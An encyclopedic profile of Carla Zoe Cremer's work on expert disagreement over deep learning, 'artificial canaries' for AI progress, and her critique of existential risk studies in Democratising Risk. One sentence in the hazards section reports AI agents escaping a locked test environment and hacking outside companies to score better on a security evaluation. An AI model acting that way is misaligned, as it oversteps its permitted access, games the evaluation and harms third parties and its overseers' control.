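# Carla Zoe Cremer on democratising risk and expert disagreement over deep learning

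## Cremer's career and the communities she wrote about

Carla Zoe Cremer is a researcher who has worked on artificial intelligence, human memory, and how scholars study threats to humanity's survival. Her three main papers date from 2021. *Deep Limitations?* examines why experts disagree about deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. *Artificial Canaries*, written with Jess Whittlestone, proposes a way to identify milestones that would give early warning of larger advances in AI. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp criticise the moral and empirical assumptions behind much research on human extinction. Cremer has also criticised the distribution of power within effective altruism, a movement that funds much of that research, and has proposed reforms to it. All of this work deals with the question of who should judge uncertain dangers and by what procedure.

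Both of her co-authors come from the same small research community. Luke Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when he and Cremer wrote their paper, and by 2024 he was a faculty fellow at the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Studies. Whittlestone has a doctorate in behavioural science and held research posts at Cambridge before she became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

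### Posts at Oxford and Cambridge

Cremer studied in Bristol, Munich and Zurich. An early profile, the Future of Life Institute's *Carla Zoe Cremer*, gives her field as AI forecasting and places her at two Cambridge centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. She was warm about the field at that point and liked that people took a newcomer's ideas seriously. But she complained that the relevant papers came from so many disciplines that she felt constantly behind, and she wanted a better way to make sure nobody was missing anything.

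By 2021 she was a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and an affiliate of the Cambridge centre. According to a CERN biography from that year, *Cremer, Carla Zoe*, she worked at the intersection of AI, neuroscience and "the democratic evaluation of tail-risks", which are improbable but extreme outcomes. Cremer also lists a winter scholarship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, another research organisation in the same circle.

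The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, where Cremer worked, in 2005, as 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* recounts. His papers of the early 2000s gave the study of existential risk its standard definitions. The institute belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, but relations between the two deteriorated. In its closing statement, the institute described "administrative headwinds" from the faculty, which froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Cremer's time there overlapped with the freeze.

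The institute also paid for her doctorate, which she began in autumn 2021. Her thesis, *Action in Memory and Memory in Action* (Cremer, 2025), has little connection to her work on catastrophe. It reports fourteen studies of how people's actions affect what they remember and how they use memory to guide later actions. In one group of experiments, adults learned which picture belonged at which point on a grid. They remembered the pairings better when the actions they had chosen during training matched the feedback they received. In another group, people who had worked out a spatial rule had to re-enact how they had behaved before they knew it, and Cremer measured where the re-enactment differed from their original behaviour.

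In her acknowledgements, Cremer thanks the institute for trusting that her education would "eventually translate into benefits for all", and adds that she still takes this mandate seriously. Her doctoral work was funded by the field she criticises, existential risk research, which counts against seeing her as a hostile outsider. Oxford's archive lists the thesis as a DPhil in experimental psychology, deposited on 20 February 2026. Her most recent documented position is as a doctoral researcher in Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, under the cognitive scientists Christopher Summerfield and Matan Mazor.

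### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It has its own funders, institutions, conferences and online forum. Effective altruists typically compare causes before choosing one. Coefficient Giving (2025), a large funder with close ties to the movement, judges a cause by how many individuals it affects and how deeply, how much money it already attracts, and how much good more money would do. Lead poisoning did well on these criteria. It accounts for around a million deaths a year, yet philanthropists were spending only 10 to 15 million dollars a year on it, and cheap measures against lead in paint and spices had already worked in several places.

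Much of the effective altruism movement's work is on health. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, credits the movement with saving about 340,000 lives through the charity recommender GiveWell, mostly with bed nets, malaria medicine, vitamin A and vaccination. Olvera, who has taken part in the movement since 2017, complains that the public now knows it for the claim that AI will kill everyone, which many members do not believe.

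Longtermism explains the move from bed nets to AI. In its mild form, it holds that people who will live in the distant future matter morally, and that what happens now can help or harm them. Strong longtermism also holds that, in some important choices, the best option is the one with the best expected effect on the far future. To calculate the expected effect, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

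A small calculation shows why this can crowd out nearly everything else. Cremer and Kemp cite a low-range estimate of 10^16 future people if humanity never leaves Earth. Suppose some policy lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Then

10^16 × 10^-6 = 10^10,

or ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. A tiny and speculative reduction in risk comes out ahead of any health programme ever attempted. The result depends on the size of the first number, on whether anyone can estimate the second, and on whether a person who might exist counts as much as one who does.

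Existential risk is usually defined as a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Bostrom's 2002 version covers any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A war that killed most people but left survivors able to rebuild would therefore be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, while the permanent loss of civilisation's prospects could qualify even if nobody died. Deciding what counts as an existential risk requires some view of what humanity's potential is, and Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the field starts from that requirement.

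Existential risk studies is the academic study of human extinction and global catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp give it four aims: to identify the risks, map their possible causes, understand the ethics of such catastrophes, and find ways to prevent them or make them less severe. In *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Beard and Hobson (2024) trace the field to a group of transhumanists at the start of this century, who valued using technology to go beyond present human biology. They hoped for great things from AI but feared that uncontrolled AI might destroy humanity first. Effective altruism later brought in money and researchers. Others joined from outside who agreed that the problem was important, "if not for the same reasons".

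That last group shows that the three overlap only partly. An effective altruist can give to malaria charities and have no interest in the far future, and a researcher can study engineered pandemics because a bad one would kill billions of people now living, without relying on longtermist calculations. But in practice the communities share people, institutions and donors. Beard and Hobson see the effect in the field's continuing focus on technologies that many of its members also want to develop, and in its common commitment to consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their outcomes.

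### Who paid for the field in 2021

Cremer and Kemp described some of the field's funding sources in a footnote to their paper. They calculated the Open Philanthropy programme totals on 1 December 2021 from the funder's public database.

| Donor | Recipient or purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Start of the Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
| Vitalik Buterin, as a supporter | AI safety programme at the Future of Life Institute | $25 million (whole programme) |
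| Open Philanthropy | Future of Humanity Institute | over $14 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Founding of the Centre for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Global catastrophic risks | over $37 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | $99 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Potential risks from AI | $196 million |

The rows may overlap because a grant to a single centre can also be counted in a programme total, so adding them up would not give a total for the whole field. Not all of the AI money was for existential risk, either. Even so, Open Philanthropy's three programme totals come to about $332 million, and the other donors listed are a few people who made fortunes in technology. Musk had also given to the Future of Humanity Institute and sat on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre, which Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype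 engineer, had co-founded.

Cremer and Kemp offered the list as an indication and did not claim it was complete, and critics chose the entries. Still, the pattern is hard to dispute. In 2021, a researcher who wanted to work on human extinction would very probably have depended on somebody on this list through one or two intermediaries, as Cremer did through her institute.

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across all causes and was looking for other donors to advise. Cremer used the old name in everything she wrote about it in 2021.

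### Deep learning around 2020

Deep learning means training many-layered artificial neural networks end to end by differentiable computation. Such a network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong the output is. Because every operation is differentiable, the training program can use calculus to find whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss. It adjusts the weights accordingly and repeats the process with more examples. "End to end" means training the whole chain together, from raw data to final answer, without engineers designing the steps in between.

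By 2019 deep learning had transformed image recognition and machine translation, and had helped a program beat the best human players at Go. Researchers disagreed about whether it could lead to general intelligence. Deep learning systems needed enormous numbers of examples to learn what a child can learn from a few, and they often failed on inputs that differed slightly from their training data. Sceptics took these failures as signs that the approach lacked something essential, while optimists expected larger networks and more data to fix them.

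There was little evidence on the effects of scale. OpenAI's language model GPT-2, released in February 2019, had 1.5 billion weights and wrote paragraphs that soon became incoherent. GPT-3, released in mid-2020, had 175 billion. It could learn a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt, which surprised many people in the field, but it also made elementary mistakes, so both camps could find support in it. People who had to plan for advanced AI in those years faced experts who drew opposite conclusions from the same results.

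### Her work from 2020 to 2024

Cremer's first widely noticed criticism was of effective altruism. In a post on the movement's forum, she objected to "value alignment", the preference for colleagues who already share the movement's values and outlook. She asked, in effect, whether a group that selects for agreement can notice its own mistakes. The post won a forum prize, which Cremer dates to July 2020.

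Two papers on AI came next. *Artificial Canaries* won the best paper award at EPAI 2020, a workshop on evaluating progress in AI, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Publications*. A journal version appeared in 2021 in the *International Journal of Interactive Multimedia and Artificial Intelligence*. *Deep Limitations?* came out the same year in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Both papers start with disagreement among experts and explore ways to use it other than averaging their views.

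*Democratising Risk* appeared as a preprint on 28 December 2021. Cremer and Kemp wrote it as equal authors and listed themselves alphabetically. They examined existential risk researchers, including Cremer's own colleagues, and called the field's dominant outlook the techno-utopian approach. Cremer also drew up a list of reforms to the way effective altruism makes decisions. That subject took on more practical importance in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had been one of the movement's largest donors, went bankrupt.

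Her research then moved towards cognitive science. In 2023 she presented a conference poster on how the order of training material affects learning. She also stayed involved in AI. Cremer lists a Zurich group on AI alignment that she started, a journal club on cognitive science and AI safety, and a workshop on the security of interacting AI systems that she helped run at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference.

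On 3 September 2024 Open Book Publishers reprinted two of the three papers in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, with *Democratising Risk* as chapter 2 and *Artificial Canaries* as chapter 17. The collection draws on researchers in and around the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its editors, Beard and Hobson, put *Democratising Risk* in the opening part, among chapters that build on the field's legacy or challenge it. Less than three years after the preprint, one of the field's main centres was treating an attack on the field's founding approach as part of the literature. This is weaker evidence of how the field as a whole regarded the paper, because the centre had employed Kemp and Cremer had been an affiliate.

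## What divided experts on deep learning, and which milestones would give early warning

Surveys of AI researchers in the 2010s mostly asked for dates. Katja Grace and colleagues, for example, asked 352 machine learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance within 45 years of 2016, but some respondents were confident it would happen within a decade, while others saw only a 10% chance by the end of the century. In *Deep Limitations?*, Cremer objected that such numbers are no guide to who has the better reasons. The survey had also recruited only at machine learning conferences, so it missed people who study intelligence in humans and animals. Cremer asked for no dates and collected the arguments instead.

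### Twenty-five interviews

In 2019 and early 2020 Cremer interviewed 25 people for 30 to 60 minutes each. She wanted as many different arguments as possible and did not seek a representative sample.

| Field | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | 8 |
| Computer science, specialising in AI | 7 |
| Philosophy | 3 |
| Cognitive psychology | 2 |
| Mathematics | 2 |
| Computational neuroscience | 2 |
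| Engineering | 1 |

The experts ranged from doctoral students to professors, and some worked in companies, but the group was narrow in other ways. Twenty-three were white men (several women declined to take part, while no men declined). Most lived in or near London, Oxford, Cambridge or San Francisco. Cremer preferred people who already knew the idea of human-level AI, so she was less likely to invite people who thought the idea silly, and the pessimists in the study may be milder than those outside it.

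Cremer asked every interviewee what limits deep learning as a route to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). She defined HLMI as algorithms that together match average adults on cognitive tests of the abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. The definition ignores the cost of running the algorithms, and she acknowledged that no such tests existed. She used it to prompt discussion and let interviewees decide which abilities mattered. She fitted her questions to each person's expertise. They included what deep learning would never be able to do, whether image recognition shows that networks understand concepts, and why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper.

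Cremer then listed every limitation that the experts had named, keeping their own terms, and arrived at 40. They range from adversarial attacks, in which a tiny change to an input makes a network misread it, to grammar and conscious perception. Next she sorted the arguments into optimistic and pessimistic ones and looked for themes that both sides used. For example, pessimists argued that networks do not form abstractions and so have limits, while optimists argued that they do and so have potential. She therefore counted abstraction as an origin of their disagreement, along with generalisation, explanatory models, the emergence of planning, and intervention.

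The rule is sensible, but it means that a worry only pessimists raised could stay on the list of limitations without ever becoming an origin, however serious it was. This may be why data efficiency is missing from the five. Pessimists complained that deep learning needed disproportionately more data for each new feature, and optimists could agree without thinking it mattered. In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) adopted Cremer's five questions and added data efficiency as a sixth, asking whether deep learning will be able to learn from just a few examples, as people do.

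Cremer did all the interviewing, note-taking and coding herself, so no second coder could catch a misreading, and she called her list of origins subjective. She reported no frequencies, so a reader cannot tell whether one person or twenty mentioned a limitation. She also declined to say which side was right, kept the experts anonymous, and left out supporting literature so that famous names and long reference lists would not sway anyone. These choices suit a catalogue of arguments, but they would not support a claim about what most experts believed, and Cremer did not make one.

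### Scale or missing insight

All 25 experts thought deep learning useful, and few took a definite stance on how far it would go. The optimists expected scale to improve performance and thought it might also produce new skills such as reasoning and planning. Some found it plausible that researchers had already made all the fundamental discoveries. "I think existing techniques would certainly work given evolutionary amounts of compute," one said, meaning something like the total computation that evolution took to produce intelligence.

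Pessimists often reasoned from animal intelligence, and they doubted that trial and error would lead researchers to a goal nobody could define. They thought that scaling was infeasible or wasteful, and that past successes might only have been the easy ones. One interviewee called the belief in continued progress "blind faith unsupported by facts".

One optimist had an argument that takes a little arithmetic. Several models of the world are in circulation, and some of them give a 50% chance of HLMI within ten years. Suppose a pessimist gives those models a combined weight of *w*. Then the pessimist's own probability must be at least 0.5 × *w*. Anyone who puts the chance at 0.1% is therefore committed to

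0.5 × *w* ≤ 0.001, so *w* ≤ 0.002,

which means being at least 99.8% sure that all of those models are wrong. That is a lot of confidence in a field where everybody professes uncertainty. The weak spot is the choice of models. A pessimist can reply that a model earns no weight merely because someone has proposed it, and the arithmetic has no answer to that.

### The five questions

Experts disagreed about whether artificial neural networks form abstract representations effectively. Optimists credited the networks' success to their ability to find useful representations without built-in human expertise. Pessimists wanted representations that were also "disentangled", so that a system that has seen red cubes and blue balls stores colour separately from shape and can recombine them. A network can label photographs very well without disentangled representations, so success at image recognition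 did not settle the disagreement.

Experts disagreed about whether deep networks' ability to generalise was a reason for optimism. Optimists were impressed that trained networks did well on test data they had not seen, while pessimists listed generalisation among the skills the networks lacked. The two groups may partly have meant different things by the word, because handling new examples from a familiar source is much easier than handling an unfamiliar situation. Cremer suspected this and named generalisation as a term that her interviewees used in different senses.

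*Is it necessary, possible and feasible to build compressed, causal, explanatory models of the environment with deep learning?* Such models could matter because a system that has learned only correlations cannot tell whether one thing causes another or only predicts it. A falling barometer needle, for example, predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. Pessimists must show both that such models are necessary and that deep learning cannot build them, while optimists need to reject only one of these claims. When confronted with missing abilities, some optimists thought deep learning could acquire them, and others thought intelligence did not require them.

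Experts disagreed about whether sufficiently complex environments would be enough for deep learning to develop hierarchical, long-term reasoning and planning. Optimists thought planning might emerge from scale. Pessimists rarely believed that data and computing power alone would produce new skills. Cremer suggested looking for games that only a planner could win, and tests that distinguish real planning from a collection of rules of thumb.

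*Will deep learning support, and require, learning by intervening in a complex, real environment?* Small children learn about objects by dropping them. If a machine must also learn by intervening, recordings will not be enough, and it will have to gather experience at the speed of the physical world. If it can learn what it needs from recordings, the internet already holds a large supply. So even if deep learning can learn by intervening, optimists have little reason for comfort if it has to learn that way.

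Cremer did not expect further argument to resolve these questions. She proposed that pessimists set tasks that would change their minds if solved, and that optimists try to solve them with deep learning.

### What has happened to the questions since

Cremer finished her interviews for the study before GPT-3 appeared, and in 2021 a critic on an online forum called some of the quotations obsolete and accused the pessimists of merely posing as serious. Cremer replied that she had written the paper so that readers could engage with the view they did not hold. She wrote that no position had rested on a few papers and that both sides relied partly on worldviews that nobody could yet falsify, so one year of progress would not decide the matter.

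In her reply, Cremer defends the debate without taking a side, and her later public comments turn to a different subject. In *Carla Cremer & Igor Krawczuk* (2023), an interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, she and Krawczuk argued that AI risk is an old problem of politics, power and control with known solutions, and that empirical work should drive ideas about threats. That view is compatible with either answer on scaling, so neither it nor her reply shows that she shares the optimism or pessimism of the people she interviewed.

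By early 2023 the optimists' case had grown stronger. Leech and colleagues still called the questions "wide-open" but noted that scale was still bringing gains. In a 2024 update they judged that the evidence had refuted the idea that language models learn only superficial correlations. They also estimated, from how far performance fell on newly constructed problems, that 20 to 60% of apparent reasoning on most tasks was recall of training data.

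Stronger evidence came in July 2025, when experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Each solved five of the six problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Mathematical reasoning and grammar were both on the interviewees' list of limitations, and neither belongs there now. The practical side of the abstraction question is also settled, since writing such proofs requires handling abstract concepts. The proofs do not show whether networks represent those concepts in the disentangled form that pessimists had in mind.

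Generalisation is less settled. The olympiad problems were new, so the models could not simply recall the answers, but the problems resembled decades of earlier ones. Success on such problems is the kind of generalisation that had already impressed the optimists, and unfamiliar situations are a harder test. The drop in performance that Leech and colleagues reported on newly constructed problems gives the pessimists some support, though it concerns older models.

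It is hard to tell from the outside whether a system has a causal model. A language model can explain why pushing a barometer needle does not bring on a storm, but people have written that explanation down many times, so a correct answer could be recall. Deep learning can support learning by intervention. In deep reinforcement learning, a system acts, observes the result and adjusts, and Leech and colleagues note that engineers have used such systems in the real world. It is still unclear whether deep learning needs intervention. Language models have learned a great deal from recorded text, which supports the optimists' view, but text may not be enough for every ability that HLMI would need.

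Leading AI systems can now plan well enough to write olympiad proofs, which require the kind of extended reasoning that pessimists doubted would emerge. But this does not test Cremer's question of whether a complex environment would be enough to produce planning, because these systems were first trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of other people's plans.

In 2021 one forum reader was fairly confident that deep learning could handle abstraction, generalisation and causal models, but much less sure about planning and intervention, because suitable training data seemed hard to obtain. The reader was right about abstraction, and right that intervention would stay partly unresolved, but was too pessimistic about planning and perhaps too optimistic about generalisation.

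### From limitations to canaries

If experts can name what AI still lacks, the order in which those gaps close might give warning of what comes next. Cremer and Whittlestone's *Artificial Canaries* uses this idea. Miners once took canaries underground because the birds reacted to bad air before people did. In the paper, a canary is a milestone that underpins several later ones. The method requires a particular event to warn of, such as HLMI or the automation of half of all jobs, and has three steps.

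Experts first name milestones on the way to the event. The organisers should ask people only about what they know. A machine learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods they use daily, and a psychologist can describe the human capacities that machines lack. Each limitation they identify then becomes a milestone.

A group of experts next draws a causal graph. Each milestone is a node, and an arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A will allow further progress on B. The experts vote when they cannot agree. *Canaries in Technology Mines*, an earlier workshop version by Cremer and Whittlestone, recommended "fuzzy cognitive maps", in which every node has a value between 0 and 1 for how far the milestone has come and every arrow can carry a weight. A computer can use these weights to simulate how progress spreads through the graph. Cremer and Whittlestone assigned no weights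 themselves.

In the last step, the experts identify the canaries, which are nodes with many outgoing arrows or bottlenecks on the only path to something important. They decide for themselves how many arrows count as "many".

The first of the paper's two illustrations is a thought experiment, with no graph or data, about the use of language technology to manipulate elections. Cremer and Whittlestone would interview people who run online influence campaigns and ask what holds them back. Suppose they answer that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Experts in language processing, child language and evolution would then map the skills that a more convincing bot needs. If many of those skills turned out to depend on sentiment analysis, the detection of emotion and opinion in text, regulators could monitor research on it or restrict access.

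The HLMI illustration uses real interviews. Cremer and Whittlestone took the limitations from Cremer's 25 experts, listed 34 of them as milestones, and drew the graph themselves. They found three candidate canaries:

- representations that allow variable binding (attaching symbols to what a system has learned) and disentanglement;
- flexible memory, the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge;
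- positing unobservables, meaning the use of concepts such as number or intention that are not visible in a scene.

Flexible memory shows how the graph works. An arrow leads to it from representation, because raw images are too bulky to store, so a system first needs a compact, abstract version. Five other milestones depend on flexible memory.

| Milestone | Why it needs flexible memory |
|---|---|
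| Reinterpretation | The system has to retrieve and alter what it stored earlier |
| Learning from dynamic data | It has to find and modify old data as new data arrive |
| Continual learning | The same, over a long period |
| Navigating brittle environments | When rewards come late, it has to remember its actions and keep revising its guess about what worked |
| Analogical reasoning | It has to compare a new observation with earlier ones |

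A jump in flexible memory would therefore be an early sign of progress on all five, and a jump in representation would be an even earlier one.

One of these links, that analogical reasoning depends on flexible memory, can be checked against what happened. By early 2023, according to Leech and colleagues, large language models could identify analogies, yet most AI systems had no lasting memory between sessions and could not learn continually. Analogical reasoning therefore seems to have come before the memory it was supposed to need. A defender could answer that a model's weights, or the text in its prompt, already count as flexible memory. Perhaps they do, but then the milestone is too vague for anyone to tell when it has been reached. In their workshop paper, Cremer and Whittlestone suggested developing benchmarks for canaries, and without such benchmarks the graph is very hard to use.

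Another problem is the assumption that abilities arrive one after another. Leech and colleagues describe models that picked up many skills nobody had trained them for, some of which researchers discovered only after building the model. When one training run produces grammar, reading comprehension and analogy together, the early milestone gives no advance warning of the later ones.

The choice of canaries also depends heavily on who draws the arrows in the graph. The workshop paper used the same interviews and had the same two authors, but it named only two canaries and posited no unobservables. The two authors acknowledged this and called the graph "far from definitive", since the method's value was supposed to come from deliberation among a group of experts.

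### Time for citizens to take part

Cremer and Whittlestone wanted the warnings to serve the public as well as regulators. A few governments and large companies shape AI, and the people it affects usually hear of a development only once it is in use. Participatory technology assessment aims to involve them sooner, through methods such as citizen juries, deliberative polls and scenario exercises. Its supporters argue that ordinary people know things about using a technology that its designers do not, and that the errors of a diverse group tend to cancel out. In her work with Kemp, Cremer argues more broadly for democratic decisions about risk.

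These exercises are expensive and public attention is limited, so organisers were meant to use canaries to decide which technology to bring to citizens and when. Once a warning sign appeared, they would gather the people most likely to be affected, give them the experts' map, and let them deliberate before the later milestones were reached. Both governments and AI companies could hold such assessments. Cremer and Whittlestone cited Taiwan's open consultations on technology policy as evidence that this can work, and warned against consultations that only lend legitimacy to a decision already made.

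They favour a low threshold for calling something a canary because a missed warning is worse than a false one. But this means more alarms, and each one uses up some of the public attention they want to save. They also concede that a good map of milestones could show researchers what to work on next, and so speed up the progress it was meant to warn of.

The scheme depends above all on how much time passes between the warning and the event. In a hypothetical case from AI hacking, a model breaks into a small, weakly defended test network for the first time, and six months later another model breaks into a well-protected one.

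The first break-in would not quite be a canary in Cremer and Whittlestone's sense, because the weak network is an easier test of the same ability and not a separate skill that unlocks others. It could still serve as a warning, but a government would have only those six months to notice the result, recruit and brief a citizen jury, hear its conclusions and act on them. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged that some canaries might leave very little time, and suggested that later versions of the graph should estimate the delay along each arrow.

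## The case made in "Democratising Risk" and the objections to it

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argue that the people who will bear a risk should help decide whether to take it. They reach this conclusion through a long criticism of the techno-utopian approach (TUA), the dominant outlook in existential risk studies. Citizen juries on AI are one application of their argument.

The TUA combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. On this view, an advanced future could contain enormous numbers of posthuman beings who live better lives than people do now. Losing that future would be an existential catastrophe, which people have an overwhelming duty to prevent, by exceptional measures if necessary.

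Some people who saw drafts told Cremer and Kemp that no such approach existed. "Democratising Risk" treats it as an ideal type, a simplified model that real authors match to different degrees, much as "capitalism" covers many different economies. This makes the label hard to refute with a single counterexample, but it also makes it hard to tell which authors a given criticism applies to. Several of the objections below arise from that difficulty.

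Bostrom defines existential risk partly in terms of technological maturity, the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. If humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years but stopped inventing before it reached that level, this would be an existential catastrophe by his definition, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

Extinction and stagnation can share a category without being equally bad, but the approach's own numbers make them almost equally bad for someone who simply adds up lives. A long future on Earth holds about 10^16 lives on the low estimate, and a mature civilisation of digital minds holds at least 10^52. On these figures, the losses from extinction and stagnation differ by one part in 10^36.

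### How unusual the outlook is

Cremer and Kemp call this a fringe position, but their evidence is thin. In a survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 23.6% favoured consequentialism, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. But 25.9% favoured deontology, its best-known rival, so by this standard every moral theory is a minority view. For transhumanism, Cremer and Kemp cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties. The survey covered only members, so it can't show how many outsiders agree with them, as Cremer and Kemp acknowledge.

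Surveys of the public are more useful. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber questioned 2,507 people in Britain and the United States for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Most wanted to prevent extinction but did not think it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left survivors who could recover. More people thought it uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to consider the long term, and especially if extinction meant losing a utopian future. Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues later surveyed people in the United States and China for *How Important Is the End of Humanity?* and found that they wanted much more spending on preventing extinction. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be around 30% for preventing extinction to become the top priority.

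Most people do not start out with longtermist priorities, though many move towards them when given a description of a good future. Cremer and Kemp grant that an unpopular view may still be true, but they worry about relying on one unusual view when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

One reader, in the forum thread under Cremer and Kemp's announcement of the paper, thought the point made little practical difference. Someone who wants eight billion ordinary humans to live happily on Earth for another 100,000 years, and who gives each future generation 1% of the weight of the present one, would still make preventing extinction a high priority. With 80-year lifetimes there would be 1,250 more generations, which together would count for 12.5 times as much as everyone now alive. But this person would sacrifice a billion living people only if doing so cut extinction risk by nearly a full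 percentage point, whereas Bostrom's numbers would justify the same sacrifice for a vastly smaller reduction.

### Values hidden in definitions

Later definitions of existential risk avoid Bostrom's open commitment to technology. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risk as a threat to "humanity's longterm potential" and leaves the content of that potential to be decided in a "Long Reflection" once humanity is safe. Cremer and Kemp find this circular, because nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe before deciding what it consists of. They also think Ord's book supplies that content anyway, with space settlement and transhumanism. They prefer Bostrom's definition in one respect, because readers can at least see its values and reject them.

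They propose to separate four subjects:

- extinction ethics, on how bad human extinction would be and why;
- existential ethics, on which forms of society are good, and so on what humanity's potential is;
- catastrophic risk, on what contributes to global catastrophes and how likely they are;
- extinction risk, on what contributes to the end of the species.

Scientists can study the last two while philosophers argue about the first two. This is probably the paper's most usable proposal, and it would prevent a common mistake. Journalists have reported Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century as a chance of extinction, although his figure also covers permanent collapse and dystopia. The separation cannot be complete because someone still has to choose which risks deserve study, and Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always involve some values.

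### Hazards and risks

Books on existential risk usually list hazards, such as engineered pandemics, AI, nuclear war and asteroids. Climate scientists also consider exposure (who or what is in harm's way), vulnerability (how easily it suffers damage) and response (the harm that countermeasures do). Cremer and Kemp illustrate the difference with a scheme to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The scheme looks modest as a hazard, but if a war stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had masked would return quickly and add to the war's damage.

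"Democratising Risk" concludes that researchers should ask how much a process adds to the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world, instead of asking whether it is an existential risk. That seems right, but the paper doesn't assess any risk this way, so it is unclear how far this approach would change the field's priorities.

They also complained that researchers rank AI above climate change because a speculative danger is harder to rule out. More evidence of danger from AI has since emerged. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on a security evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This was an observed failure of control, though far short of extinction.

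### Bostrom's sum

Cremer and Kemp's main example of false precision is an expected-value calculation by Bostrom. In their account, Bostrom assumes a 1% chance that 10^54 people will come to exist. He concludes that a measure which lowered existential risk by only a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would do as much good as saving a billion lives 100 billion times over.

The reduction is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2 = 10^-20, and the stated result is 10^11 × 10^9 = 10^20 lives. But the premises give a much larger number:

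10^54 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^32.

The passage comes from Bostrom's 2013 article, not the 2002 one that Cremer and Kemp cite. In the 2013 article, the figure of 10^54 refers to years of life, which Bostrom converts to 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Cremer and Kemp turned years into people, which accounts for a factor of 100. The rest of the error is Bostrom's own, as readers worked out in a forum thread, *help me understand this expected value calculation*.

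| Version | Future lives | After the 1% chance | Value of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cremer and Kemp's paraphrase | 10^54 | 10^52 | 10^32 |
| Bostrom's 2013 premises | 10^52 | 10^50 | 10^30 |
| Bostrom's stated conclusion | – | – | 10^20 |

Bostrom therefore understated his result ten-billion-fold. One reader wondered whether he meant the old British billion of 10^12, but then the premises give 10^24 and the conclusion 10^26, which still do not match. The error does not weaken his argument, since the correct figure is even larger, but it shows how little intuition anyone has for such numbers.

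Cremer and Kemp's deeper objection is that nobody has a method for arriving at the 1%. They also raise Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance he is honest seems to justify handing over a wallet. They suggest ignoring dangers below some threshold of plausibility. A critic in the forum thread replied that such a threshold could also rule out voting, because one vote often has less than a one in ten million chance of deciding an American election. That is a problem for a threshold based on probability alone. It matters less if the test is whether a danger fits existing knowledge, which Cremer and Kemp also mention, because elections clearly fit what we know.

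The philosopher David Thorstad later attacked sums of this kind from another side, in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. An enormous future requires humanity to survive for an enormous time, and so requires the risk in each century to become tiny. Suppose instead that the risk stays at *r* per century. People who survive this century can then expect 1/*r* centuries in all, counting the present one, so lowering this century's risk by *d* adds only *d*/*r*. With *r* at one in six and *d* at one percentage point,

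0.01 × 6 = 0.06 centuries,

or six years. If humanity could otherwise expect a billion years, the same reduction would add ten million.

Ord replied that Bostrom's argument requires only a small chance that risk eventually falls very low, and that the nautilus family has lasted about 500 million years. But he agreed that most of the expected value then comes from an unlikely extreme. He also agreed that this may be a reason to distrust expected value as the measure, which is close to Cremer and Kemp's view.

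### Dangerous remedies

Cremer and Kemp worry that governments could use the fear of extinction to justify almost anything. They cite American surveillance after the attacks of September 2001 and the president's sole power to launch a nuclear attack, which arose from the nuclear threat. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster.

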